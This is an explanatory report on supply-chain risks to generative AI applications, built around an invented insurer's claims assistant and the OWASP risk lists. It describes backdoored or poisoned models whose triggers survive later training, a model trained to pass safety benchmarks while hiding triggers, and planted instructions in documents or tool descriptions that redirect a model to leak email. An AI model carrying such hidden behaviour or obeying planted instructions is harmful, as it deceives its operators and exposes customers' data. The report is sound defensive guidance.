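# Supply-chain risk in generative AI: training data, model weights, libraries, plugins and cloud services

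## What a generative AI application is built from, and who supplies it

A generative AI application, such as a customer-service chatbot or a coding assistant, is software built around a model that produces text, images or code on request. Training a capable model from scratch takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so many organisations start with a model that someone else has trained and add data, software and online services from other suppliers. Much of this material is distributed through Hugging Face, a website for publishing and downloading models and datasets. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, counted 2,942,466 public models there.

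These parts, and the people and companies that make, store and deliver them, form the application's supply chain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that AI is software, so it inherits the usual reliance on other people's code. AI also adds its own dependencies, including data that someone has collected and scored, models that third parties trained, and plugins. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre notes that applications built on large language models (models that work with text) often have more outside components than traditional software, which leaves more places for something to go wrong.

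### What counts as a supply-chain attack

A component is any data, model, code, plugin or service that someone else supplies for an AI application. A supply-chain attack compromises a component before the victim adopts it on trust.

The US government definition in NIST's *supply chain attack* glossary entry is broader. It covers any incident in which an adversary exploits weaknesses in the target's "product or service supply network", whether the suppliers are inside or outside the organisation. The narrower definition suits a builder better because it focuses on the moment of acceptance, when the builder can still refuse what is supplied. NIST refers to a similar moment when it describes, under supply-chain risk management, implants and other vulnerabilities "inserted prior to installation".

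Customers accept a supplier's component again each time it is updated. According to SecurityWeek, NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describe attackers breaking into a vendor and poisoning its software, which customers then receive as a new product or an update. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) treats updates as a separate stage because they spread automatically, often without anyone reviewing them. A model that runs on a provider's computers is an extreme case, since the provider can change it between requests.

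*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident, and an attack as an intentional act by an adversary. A programmer's mistake in a library that reads PDF files is a vulnerability. If someone steals that programmer's password and publishes an altered version of the library, that is a supply-chain attack. Vulnerabilities are common in the packages that language models depend on. Liu, Hu and colleagues examined the published code of 52 open-source language models for *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) and found 388 third-party packages in use. About three quarters of the projects that listed their dependencies included at least one version with a known vulnerability, and half of the vulnerabilities had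 gone undisclosed for more than 56 months.

The distinction between accidental flaws and malicious changes matters because their remedies conflict. The usual way to fix an accidental flaw is to install the newest version quickly, but if a malicious change comes, it is likely to come in the newest version. A review has to deal with both. Jon Boyens of NIST made the same point to companies at a panel that Cybersecurity Dive covered. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries lists poor-quality training data as a supply-chain risk but describes it as "not an intentional attack".

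Supply-chain risk is also often confused with attacks on the running application, especially prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. NIST explains that this works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel. A user can type the text directly. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in an email, web page or document that the application later reads.

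A supply-chain attack can also involve prompt injection. NIST distinguishes poisoning, in which the attacker controls training data or the model itself, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker controls outside resources that the model reads while it is working. Suppose a builder buys a collection of documents and loads it into the application, and one document contains a planted instruction. The attack ends in prompt injection, but it is still a supply-chain attack because the attacker tampered with a component before the builder accepted it. The same instruction in a letter that a customer sends later is an attack on the running application. The two texts look alike to the model, but they differ in who had a chance to check them and when.

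### The basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Developers give a model's size in parameters, roughly the number of weights. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight fills about 16 gigabytes. Pretraining is the first, long stage of training on broad data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It can change all the weights or produce an adapter, a small file of extra weights (often made by a method called LoRA) that changes how the original model behaves.

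A model hub is a site such as Hugging Face where people publish and download models and datasets. According to Erfan and colleagues, a model's page there can hold the model files, configuration files, tokenizer files (the tokenizer cuts text into the units a model reads) and a model card describing the model's purpose, training data and limitations. Package registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, do the same for software libraries. Ordinary software also has package managers, programs that fetch a library along with whatever else it needs. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) identifies the absence of package managers from model hubs as a significant problem.

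A credential is a password, key or token that grants access to a system. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes, and a signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or identity approved the file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that hashes and signatures confirm that a file matches what its source published, but do not detect changes made before publication. A dataset poisoned before release can therefore still have a valid hash.

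A bad component can do harm through hidden code or hidden behaviour. Hidden code runs on the computer that loads or installs the component. Hidden behaviour is unwanted conduct stored in a model's weights, so there is no program code to find. The best-known example is the backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word or phrase. An attacker can create a backdoor by altering a model directly or by data poisoning, which means placing material in a dataset so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants.

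### The components, in order of entry

The table lists components in the order in which they usually enter a system, and it includes four terms that need defining. Retrieval data are documents that an application looks up and gives to the model to use when it answers. A model gateway passes an application's requests to one or more model providers and stores the access keys for them. A tool server is a program that lets a model take actions such as sending email. A container image is a package containing a program and nearly everything it needs to run.

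| Component | Who supplies it | Form in which it arrives | What its compromise gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Website owners, dataset publishers, the model's developer | Rarely as files; the builder receives only its effect on the weights | Influence over every application built on the model, possibly through a backdoor |
| Fine-tuning data | Labelling firms, hub users, the builder's own staff | Files of example requests and answers | Influence over the model's conduct in the builder's own task |
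| Weights | Model developers, and people who republish converted copies | Large files from a hub, with configuration and tokenizer | Hidden behaviour; in some file formats, hidden code as well |
| Adapters | Companies and individuals on hubs | A small file loaded on top of the base model | Much the same as weights, from a smaller and often more obscure source |
| Retrieval data | Publishers, business partners, staff | Documents copied into a searchable store | False facts in answers; planted instructions |
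| Libraries | Volunteer and company maintainers, through registries | Packages that install further packages | Hidden code running with the application's permissions |
| Model gateway | An open-source project or a vendor | A program the builder runs, or an online service | The requests and answers that pass through it, and the providers' keys |
| Plugins and tool servers | Software vendors, individual developers | A local program or remote service, with descriptions that the model reads | Whatever the tool can reach, such as mail or files, and a way to feed the model instructions |
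| Hosted models | Model companies, cloud providers | Answers over the network | Sight of the requests and control of the answers |
| Cloud computers | Cloud and GPU-rental firms, makers of container images | Rented machines running disk or container images | Control of what runs there, including weights, data and credentials |

Each row has its own kind of attacker. Batzolis and colleagues distinguish outsiders who tamper with public data or upstream code, insiders such as dishonest data labellers, and intermediaries such as hub operators and library maintainers, who control material before it reaches the builder. A team can easily overlook the intermediaries if it checks who made a model but not who stored it.

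The early rows deserve more suspicion than their distance from the finished product suggests. Batzolis and colleagues judge that later controls seldom repair a compromise introduced while a model is being made, and NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by a later user and additional safety training. A builder who fine-tunes a doubtful model on clean examples should therefore not assume that the result is clean. Hidden behaviour may achieve little by itself, however. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, an entry in the American research organisation's catalogue of attacks on AI, notes that an attacker sometimes needs a second form of access to complete the attack. For example, a backdoor has no effect until somebody gets its trigger into the model's input.

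The rows also overlap. MITRE's *Container Registry* describes an attack in which an adversary uploads an altered container image under the name of a trusted one, and automated systems fetch it. The image may contain a model, so a team could check the model's weights on the hub and then run a different copy from the image.

### An invented insurer and its first inventory

A hypothetical insurer is building a claims assistant. The assistant reads a customer's claim, looks up the relevant policy, drafts a decision for a member of staff and emails the customer to ask for missing paperwork. It uses an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model from a hub, with an adapter that a third party made for insurance language. The insurer fine-tunes this combination on 20,000 examples of claims and good replies. A store of policy documents supplies the retrieval data, a tool server sends the emails, and the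 whole system runs on rented GPUs, the processors on which most AI models run. When the GPUs are busy, a model gateway sends requests to a hosted model instead.

The team's first list has eight lines, one for each thing it remembers choosing. The list comes from memory, so the next step is to compare it with the system. An engineer looks through the dependency files, the container images, the folders that hold weights and the gateway's settings, then checks which outside addresses the application contacts and which credentials it holds. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends recording versions along with the models, datasets, connectors and plugins in use, and the insurer adds the supplier, the place of download and the employee responsible. (A machine-readable list of this kind is a bill of materials.)

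The team then asks of every line what came with it. In the invented case the answers look like this:

| What the team chose | What arrived through it | What the team cannot yet fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Tokenizer, configuration, chat template (a small program that arranges each conversation before the model reads it), pretraining data | Most of the pretraining sources |
| Third party's adapter | The data its maker trained it on | Where that data came from |
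| 20,000 fine-tuning examples | A labelling contractor, its staff, and a hosted model that drafted some replies | Which replies the model drafted |
| Policy documents | File converters, a database, and a second, smaller model that indexes text for search | Who last edited the older documents |
| Model gateway | Dozens of libraries; a key to the hosted model | Which libraries it actually uses |
| Email tool server | More libraries, tool descriptions, a credential for the claims mailbox | Who maintains the server |
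| Rented GPUs | Container image, drivers, the rental firm's administrators | Who built the base image |
| Hosted fallback model | The provider's own data, weights, software and suppliers | Nearly everything |

The middle column includes the model that indexes the documents and the one that helped the contractor write replies, though nobody on the team had thought of either as part of the application. Fine-tuning also produces a new set of weights that exists nowhere else. The insurer made these weights, but they inherit any flaws in the base model, the adapter and the examples, and the team lists them with all three as sources.

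An inventory of an application's components can include libraries many levels down, because each package declares its dependencies and a program can follow them. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) traced the parts of 3,859 applications on Hugging Face. The applications' dependency files named 6,089 libraries (counting each version separately), and those libraries depended on 2,773 more. Nearly half of the library chains were seven levels deep, and the longest had fifteen levels. An inventory copied from the dependency file alone would miss everything below the first level.

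Models and data are much harder to trace. Of the models those applications used directly, 42.8% were fine-tuned from other models, and one family of models reached a depth of 40. Only 308 of the 3,859 applications mentioned their datasets, so Ma and colleagues had to search the models' descriptions for more. Their sample consists of public projects, many with few users, so a regulated insurer would probably document its own choices better, though it would still download from the same hub. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) began with models that had at least one "like" on Hugging Face and added their ancestors. They could connect 39,942 of the resulting 152,246 models, about a quarter, to a training dataset they could identify. Those connections depend on what uploaders chose to declare for a model or its ancestors, and a model may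 also have been trained on datasets that weren't declared.

The insurer should therefore expect blanks in the right-hand column and mark each one "unknown", with the name of the supplier it asked and the date. If the adapter's training data is unknown, the team has reason to test the adapter harder or choose another. The team should identify the maintainer of the email tool server, if unknown, before the assistant goes live, because that server holds a credential for a mailbox full of customers' claims.

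## Which lessons of ordinary software supply-chain attacks carry over

Security teams were checking third-party software long before anyone downloaded a language model, and the insurer probably already has tools for this. Some of these controls work unchanged on model weights, but others depend on properties of program code that weights lack.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the company's build system, the machines that turn source code into a finished program. They added hidden code while those machines built Orion, so the source code looked normal to SolarWinds' programmers. The company signed the altered program and sent it out during 2020 as a routine update. Thousands of customers installed it, including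 US government departments, and the attackers chose a much smaller number to spy on. The security company FireEye uncovered the campaign that December while investigating a break-in to its own systems.

XZ Utils is a free compression library that most versions of Linux include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years sending in useful changes, and the volunteer who ran the project gradually handed over control of its releases. In early 2024 Jia Tan published two versions with hidden code that would have let an attacker run commands on affected servers. Part of the code was in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was in the downloadable releases but not in the project's public source repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the hidden code in March because logins on a test machine had slowed slightly. Most Linux users had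 not yet received the new versions.

Both attacks arrived in an update from a supplier that the victims had good reason to trust, so the people most at risk were those who followed the usual advice to stay up to date. One altered release could reach every user of the product. Checking its hash or signature would not have helped, because the bad version came from the supplier's own release process.

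AI components can be attacked in the same ways. An application that fetches the latest version of a model by name will take whatever the account holder, or a thief with the account holder's credentials, last uploaded. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, where some maintainers can change hundreds of models. It also cites press reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a model's training, roughly as the SolarWinds attackers interfered with a software build.

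### Six familiar controls, tried on a model

Meiklejohn and colleagues compare training code to source code, training data to some of a program's dependencies, the training run to the build, and the trained model to the finished program. If these parallels were exact, every software control would have a working equivalent for models.

Reading the source code is the most direct way to check a program, though few builders read every library they install, and XZ Utils shows that an attacker can hide code where reviewers rarely look. Reading also works on the files that come with a model's weights, such as Python files, configuration and the chat template, and on small datasets. The insurer's staff, for example, could read a good part of their 20,000 fine-tuning examples. Anyone can open a weights file and print its eight billion numbers, but no single number stands for a rule such as "reject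 claims from this postcode", so a reader cannot pick out the ones that should not be there. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in a non-profit group's widely used list of security risks, calls models "binary black boxes" and says that inspecting them without running them gives little assurance.

Comparing hashes carries over almost unchanged, and it takes little time. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the 30-gigabyte repository of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model about the size of the insurer's, in just over a second on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Their largest model, at nearly 2,300 gigabytes, took 32 minutes. As with datasets, though, a match shows only that the file has not changed since the reference hash was made, so weights poisoned before release will still pass.

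The hash is more useful if the insurer records it at the time of testing, because it then ties the test results to one exact file and any later change shows up as a mismatch. The team also has to hash the small text files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who leaves the weights alone, alters the surrounding code and metadata, and uploads the bundle again as if it were the official release. According to the paper, existing integrity checks rarely cover templates and configuration.

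Rebuilding from source could have exposed the tampering at SolarWinds. This check needs a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces the same file. If an independent party then compiles the source on clean machines and gets a different file, something has gone wrong in one of the builds. Natanzi and Tang list reproducible builds among the defences for packaged models. The method suits the software that loads and runs a model, but rebuilding the weights means retraining the model.

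Suppose that the developer of the insurer's 8-billion-parameter model trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the units of text that a model reads. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Repeating the training would take about 38 years on one GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or two weeks on a thousand of them. That would be a large expense for checking a component that the insurer downloaded for free. The insurer also lacks the training data, since it could not identify most of the pretraining sources when it made its inventory.

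Even with the data and money to retrain a model, the result would be hard to interpret. GPUs that add the same numbers in a different order round them differently, and the differences grow over a long training run, so repeating the original training correctly will usually produce different weights and a different hash. Matching weights would not show that the model is safe either, because retraining on poisoned data reproduces the poisoning. Software has the same weakness, since malicious source code compiles into a malicious program. Cryptographers have tried to replace retraining with a proof that a particular training run took place. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, some of these methods require the developer to give the checker the whole training dataset, while those that keep the data private are so demanding that nobody has made them work for large models.

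A builder can still repeat the small steps. If a stranger offers a converted copy of a well-known model, the insurer can download the original and do the conversion itself. It can also combine the base model and the adapter itself instead of downloading them already combined. Each step removes an intermediary, but neither verifies the original weights.

Scanning for known flaws carries over in part. Library scanners compare names and versions with public lists of vulnerabilities, most of which have a catalogue number called a CVE identifier. The nearest equivalent for models is a database kept by the security company Protect AI, which listed 16,977 flagged models by January 2026 (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*). It covers code that runs when a file loads, unsafe operations that run when the model is in use, and backdoors built into a model's architecture,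 the arrangement of its calculations. Scanners can recognise the structure these leave in the file. A backdoor that exists only in ordinary weights leaves no such structure, and the available tests for one have serious limits. A list of known bad files will also miss a fine-tuned copy of a bad model, because the copy has a new name and a new hash.

Patching is the lesson that carries over least well. A programmer who learns of a flaw in a library can usually find the faulty lines, change them and run tests to check that everything else still works. Training adjusts a model's weights together, and each weight can contribute to many different answers, so there is usually no single place from which to remove an unwanted behaviour. Researchers can edit particular facts in a model using methods such as ROME, but OWASP mentions ROME as an attacker's tool. It cites PoisonGPT, a published model whose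 makers changed its parameters directly so that it spread misinformation.

Unlike those editors, who knew what they wanted to change, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't target the backdoor or reliably confirm a repair. The defender can only train the model further or replace it. Further training may leave the backdoor in place, as it did in the research that NIST cites, and either remedy can alter answers that were fine before, so the insurer would have to run all its tests again.

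A recall needs someone to withdraw the bad version and every user to find out whether they have it. Hubs can manage the withdrawal, or at least put a warning on the model's page, but that warning may not reach everyone who uses the model or a version derived from it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* found 3,757 of the flagged models, about 22%, named in public GitHub code across 5,040 projects. People had also fine-tuned 419 further models from them. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, appeared in 449 projects and 82 public web applications. Only four of the 24 models fine-tuned from it had moved to a safer file format.

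These figures probably overstate the danger, since naming a model in code does not prove that anyone loaded the unsafe file, and the most-mentioned model was one Hugging Face keeps for testing. But they do show how far a recall would have to reach. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2024) adds that flaws may also pass between models when somebody merges them. A builder can make its own part of a recall workable by recording each model's ancestors, as the insurer did for its fine-tuned weights.

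| Control | On libraries and other code | On model weights | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the source | Possible, though slow and easy to evade | The numbers have no readable meaning | No, except for accompanying code, templates and small datasets |
| Comparing hashes | Detects any change from a reference copy | Does the same, at little cost | Yes, but a match is no evidence of good behaviour |
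| Rebuilding from source | Can expose a tampered build | Requires retraining, usually without the data | Only for small steps such as conversion |
| Scanning for known flaws | Matches versions to public lists | Finds hidden code and known bad files | In part; it misses behaviour learned in training |
| Patching | Changes the faulty lines | Requires more training or a replacement, then full retesting | No |
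| Recalling | Withdraws a version; inventories locate it | Misses copies, merges and fine-tuned descendants | In part, if the builder has recorded a model's ancestry |

### A known problem or a new one

One reading, which Meiklejohn and colleagues support, is that AI has the same supply-chain problems as other software and has been slow to adopt the known remedies. Most of the incidents they collect use methods already familiar from attacks on ordinary software: malware in downloads, stolen account tokens, lookalike names and compromised libraries. They concede that technical measures may never prevent many of these attacks, but their reasons, such as the long failure to stop malware and the ease of deceiving people, also apply to ordinary software.

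Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, match OWASP's supply-chain entry to two established types of software weakness: including functions from an untrusted source, and downloading code without checking its integrity. In 2019, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* had already described an attacker tampering with a shared collection of image-recognition models, and noted 22 models that had no hash to check.

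On this view, the remaining work is mostly adoption. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used its existing signing feature. They expect critics to object that better tools would be premature or too expensive. In response, they point to their timings and propose introducing the first measures at the hubs rather than in machine-learning frameworks or other low-level tools. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes Google's open-source security team working on this with Sigstore, a signing system already used for ordinary software. A defender of this view could add that SolarWinds' customers could not read Orion's source code either, but still had ways to protect themselves.

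But FireEye's analysts could take the altered Orion program apart, find the hidden code and publish ways to detect it. Nobody can yet do that reliably with a large model's weights. OWASP gives an example close to the insurer's situation, in which an attacker fine-tunes a popular open-weight model to perform well in insurance and removes important safety features. The attacker also trains it to score highly on safety benchmarks while keeping narrowly targeted triggers. Such a model could pass every familiar check. The signature is valid and the hash matches because the attacker is the publisher. The file need not contain any program code for a scanner to find, and the test scores look good because the attacker prepared the model for those tests.

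The two sides disagree less than they seem to. OWASP recommends patching, hashes, signing and bills of materials alongside adversarial testing, while Meiklejohn and colleagues accept that a signature alone shows nothing about "what a model actually does". They differ over how much weight to give hidden behaviour. Conventional software controls deal with most of the risk if attackers mainly steal accounts and plant malware, but they do not stop the main form of attack if attackers can profit from training bad conduct into models that people then adopt.

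### What developers of AI projects report

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, offer some evidence on where problems appear. They began with models on Hugging Face that had at least one "like" and one download, followed the links to related projects on GitHub, and collected about 2.2 million discussions from the two sites. Only about 1% of these contained security keywords, so the researchers trained a small language model to recognise security discussions that did not use the obvious words, and ended up with 312,868 posts. They then closely read a sample of 753 security posts and labelled the problems and solutions in each.

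Their definition of a security issue includes accidents as well as attacks. A post could receive several labels, so the table counts mentions, not posts.

| Area | Examples | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | Crashes, unsafe file loading, bad default settings | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and ecosystem | Vulnerable packages, excessive permissions | 339 | 289 |
| Model | Malicious or runaway output, manipulated prompts | 164 | 33 |
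| Data | Leaks, contaminated datasets | 77 | 6 |

About 84% of the problems concern software and tools, which supports the view that most of them are familiar. The largest group, with 325 mentions, is incompatibilities between files, frameworks and machines. Many security specialists would call these ordinary bugs, but excluding them only lowers the share to 80%. Some problems with models also had conventional fixes. For example, when TensorFlow users discussed images that deceive a model after resizing, the proposed fix was to check the program's inputs better.

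However, developers mentioned roughly one solution for every two problems in software and tools, and only one for every six in models and data. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers treat models and data as "immutable black boxes" and work around their flaws, for instance by rewording a prompt. This is consistent with the comparison above, which suggests that weights are hard to patch.

The study cannot establish how common hidden behaviour is. Most of its model problems involve bad output or manipulated prompts, with no sign that anyone tampered with the model before its users adopted it. The sample also depends on what developers notice. When Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, was attacked, users saw that their machines were mining cryptocurrency and that something was wrong with the published package. One discussion of the attack drew over 150 interactions. A backdoor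 that activates only on a rare phrase produces no such visible signs, so developers have no reason to post about it. The study also covered only open-source projects, so companies that rely on closed models may have a different mix of problems.

Only 320 of the 312,868 posts, about one in a thousand, linked to a CVE identifier. Many of the posts describe issues that would never qualify for one, but a team that watches only the official lists will learn of some problems late, so the insurer should also follow the discussion pages of the components it uses.

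The insurer should start with the ordinary controls, because they are cheap and address most of the problems developers report. It can pin each model file to a recorded hash, scan the libraries, and keep the previous working version of everything so it can roll back. The insurance adapter could pass all these checks even if its maker had trained it to reject certain claims, so the team should also test it on claims of its own and keep a member of staff responsible for every decision.

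## Using the OWASP lists to organise a review

The insurer now has an inventory and a set of controls, but it also needs to check that its review hasn't missed a whole kind of risk. Many teams do this with lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes free guidance on securing software. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks ten kinds of risk in applications built on large language models (LLMs) and suggests mitigations for each. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, such lists are meant to help developers, data scientists and security staff set priorities.

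Auditors and large customers often treat the OWASP lists as a baseline, according to Respan's *owasp llm top 10* (2026), an article from a company that sells security testing for AI. OWASP is not a regulator, and its lists have no legal force of their own.

### The supply-chain entry in three editions

Supply-chain risk has had its own entry in all three editions, and so has poisoning. Plugins had one only in 2023.

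| Subject | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | LLM05 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | LLM03 Supply Chain | LLM04 Supply Chain |
| Poisoning | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning |
| Plugins | LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design | Split between LLM06 Excessive Agency and LLM03 Supply Chain | Split between LLM03 Excessive Agency and LLM04 Supply Chain |

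A reviewer should write the year beside every OWASP number, because the numbering changes between editions. "LLM03" meant poisoned training data in 2023, the supply chain in 2025 and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) in 2026. The team should also check that it has the current edition. OWASP put the 2026 list on its resources page on 3 August 2026, but according to Eric's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026), the project's main page still presented the 2025 list as the newest when last checked on 12 August.

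OWASP's 2023 *LLM05* entry names five risks: outdated or vulnerable packages, vulnerable pre-trained models, poisoned crowd-sourced data, unmaintained models, and unclear terms from model operators. It warns that software bills of materials did not yet cover models or datasets. It mostly refers readers to LLM07 for plugins, but it recommends using reputable, tested ones and describes a flight-search plugin that generates fake links to a scam.

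OWASP's 2025 text lists nine risks. It no longer lists poisoned data as a risk, since that had its own entry, but still includes it among the example attacks. It adds licensing, weak evidence of a model's origin, malicious adapters, shared services that merge or convert models, and models that run on phones and other devices. The table groups the text's main risks and mitigations by component.

| Component | Risks in the 2025 text | Mitigations in the 2025 text |
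|---|---|---|
| Libraries and other code | Outdated or vulnerable packages, including those used only during development or fine-tuning | Scan and patch, including in development environments that hold sensitive data; keep a signed inventory; require signed code |
| Datasets | Poisoning; licences that restrict use | Vet sources; look for anomalies; record and audit licences |
| Weights | Backdoors and hidden biases; hijacked or lookalike publisher accounts; models without maintenance | Use verifiable sources, signatures and hashes; test the model on the intended task; choose a maintained version |
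| Adapters, merged models and conversions | A malicious adapter; tampering inside a shared merging or conversion service | Monitor and audit shared environments; run adversarial tests |
| Models on devices | Tampered firmware; apps repackaged with a different model | Encrypt the model and check its integrity; refuse to run on unrecognised firmware |
| Hosted models | Terms that let the operator train on the customer's data; copyrighted material in the model | Review terms and privacy policies, and repeat the review when they change |

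Some parts of the insurer's assistant are missing from this table. The 2025 text mentions cloud computers only in its example attacks, which include compromised firmware on shared servers and data left in GPU memory. None of its ten mitigations deals specifically with cloud computers. It also does not mention plugins. Respan explains that the old plugin entry's concerns went to Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool may do, and to Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from. But a reviewer using only the 2025 supply-chain text would find no mention of the insurer's email tool server. It is safer to go through the inventory line by line and use the OWASP entries to suggest questions about each component.

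In 2026 OWASP widened the supply-chain entry instead of adding new ones. According to Respan, it now covers a "promoted" model file (usually one moved from testing into live use) that is not what it is claimed to be. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, mentions malicious replacement alongside poisoning and tampering. For the insurer, this means checking that the weights on its rented GPUs are the ones it tested.

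The poisoning entry grew more. In Respan's account, it covers any point at which a system takes in, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, so it includes the insurer's policy documents as well as its fine-tuning examples. It also covers attackers who use fine-tuning to remove a model's safety behaviour or install triggers. The entry extends to the distribution of models, so it overlaps with the supply-chain entry more than before.

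### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that the project then built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to process them. Of these incidents, 6,639, or 86%, had enough detail to classify. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project leads did not want "one noisy year of data" to overrule practitioners' judgement.

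An invented example shows what those weights do. Suppose voters put a risk ninth and the incidents put it second. A weighted average of the two positions is:

0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25

Including the incidents moves the risk up about two places. OWASP's own calculation may use scores instead of positions, but Misinformation rose similarly, from ninth to seventh. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents.

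Prompt injection ranked first even though the incident count alone would have dropped it from the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to teams defending against it so heavily that few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or victims didn't report them. The data probably understate hidden behaviour too, because undetected backdoors go unreported.

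A rank compares one broad risk with nine others across many kinds of application. It does not measure how likely an attack on the insurer is or how much damage it would do. A risk can also fall in rank without shrinking. Supply Chain dropped one place in 2026, as did Data and Model Poisoning, because Excessive Agency rose above them, from sixth to third. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that another entry's fall was "a relative move on a crowded list".

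The ranking also mixes causes and consequences. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes how the new edition separates them into three rings. The outer ring contains the entry points (prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoning). The middle ring contains weaknesses that pass an attack on or make it worse, such as excessive agency. The centre contains the resulting harms (leaked data, runaway use of computing resources and misinformation). Sensitive Information Disclosure ranks second and Supply Chain fourth, but the insurer's claims data may leak through a compromised library. A team that worked down the list in order could spend its time on the leak and reach the library too late.

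### When the model becomes an actor

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. An agent is an application in which a model plans steps and carries them out through tools. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduces the ten entries, from ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack to ASI10 Rogue Agents.

The entry closest to this subject is ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. It concerns components an agent connects to while running, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links models to tools, or A2A, which links agents to one another. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give an exploit involving GitHub's MCP server as their example. A check at installation is not enough, because an agent may pick up a new tool, or a new description of an old one, after the team has finished its review.

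OWASP's LLM list covers models used as components inside an application. Its Agentic list applies when a model can take actions, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and effects on downstream systems. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security company Mend.io, suggests asking whether each AI component can call tools or other systems, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to.

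Suppose the insurer's assistant keeps no memory of a claim after processing it. A member of staff checks its draft decisions, but its emails go straight to customers, so it already acts partly on its own. OWASP's lists also overlap. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) points out that Excessive Agency, which concerns a model's power to act, is in the LLM list with a cross-reference to the Agentic one. Respan reports that OWASP recommends reading both lists, and the insurer should do so.

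### Sorting five faults in the claims assistant

To try the lists out, the insurer's team imagines five faults and looks for the entry that fits each one.

| Possible fault | Main entry | Another entry that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The library that converts PDF files has a known vulnerability, and nobody has updated it | LLM04:2026 Supply Chain | None needed |
| The adapter's maker trained it to recommend rejecting certain valid claims | LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04:2026 Supply Chain |
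| Someone at a business partner changed the payout limits in a policy document before the insurer copied it | LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM07:2026 Misinformation, once a wrong limit appears in a draft decision |
| The email tool server begins supplying a tool description that tells the model to copy messages to an outsider | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection |
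| The mailbox credential allows the assistant to read and delete every message, though it only needs to send | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse |

The adapter belongs in two entries because each leads to a different check, and the team needs both. Under Supply Chain, the team asks who made the adapter, what evidence supports that, and whether the file in use is the one it chose. Under Data and Model Poisoning, it tests whether the adapter recommends rejecting claims that the insurer should pay. The team should record the fault once, with both checks and one person responsible for them, so that its summary does not count it twice.

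The fifth fault can exist without a supply-chain attack, since the insurer may have chosen the permissions itself. It still belongs in the review because it determines how much an attacker could do with a compromised tool server.

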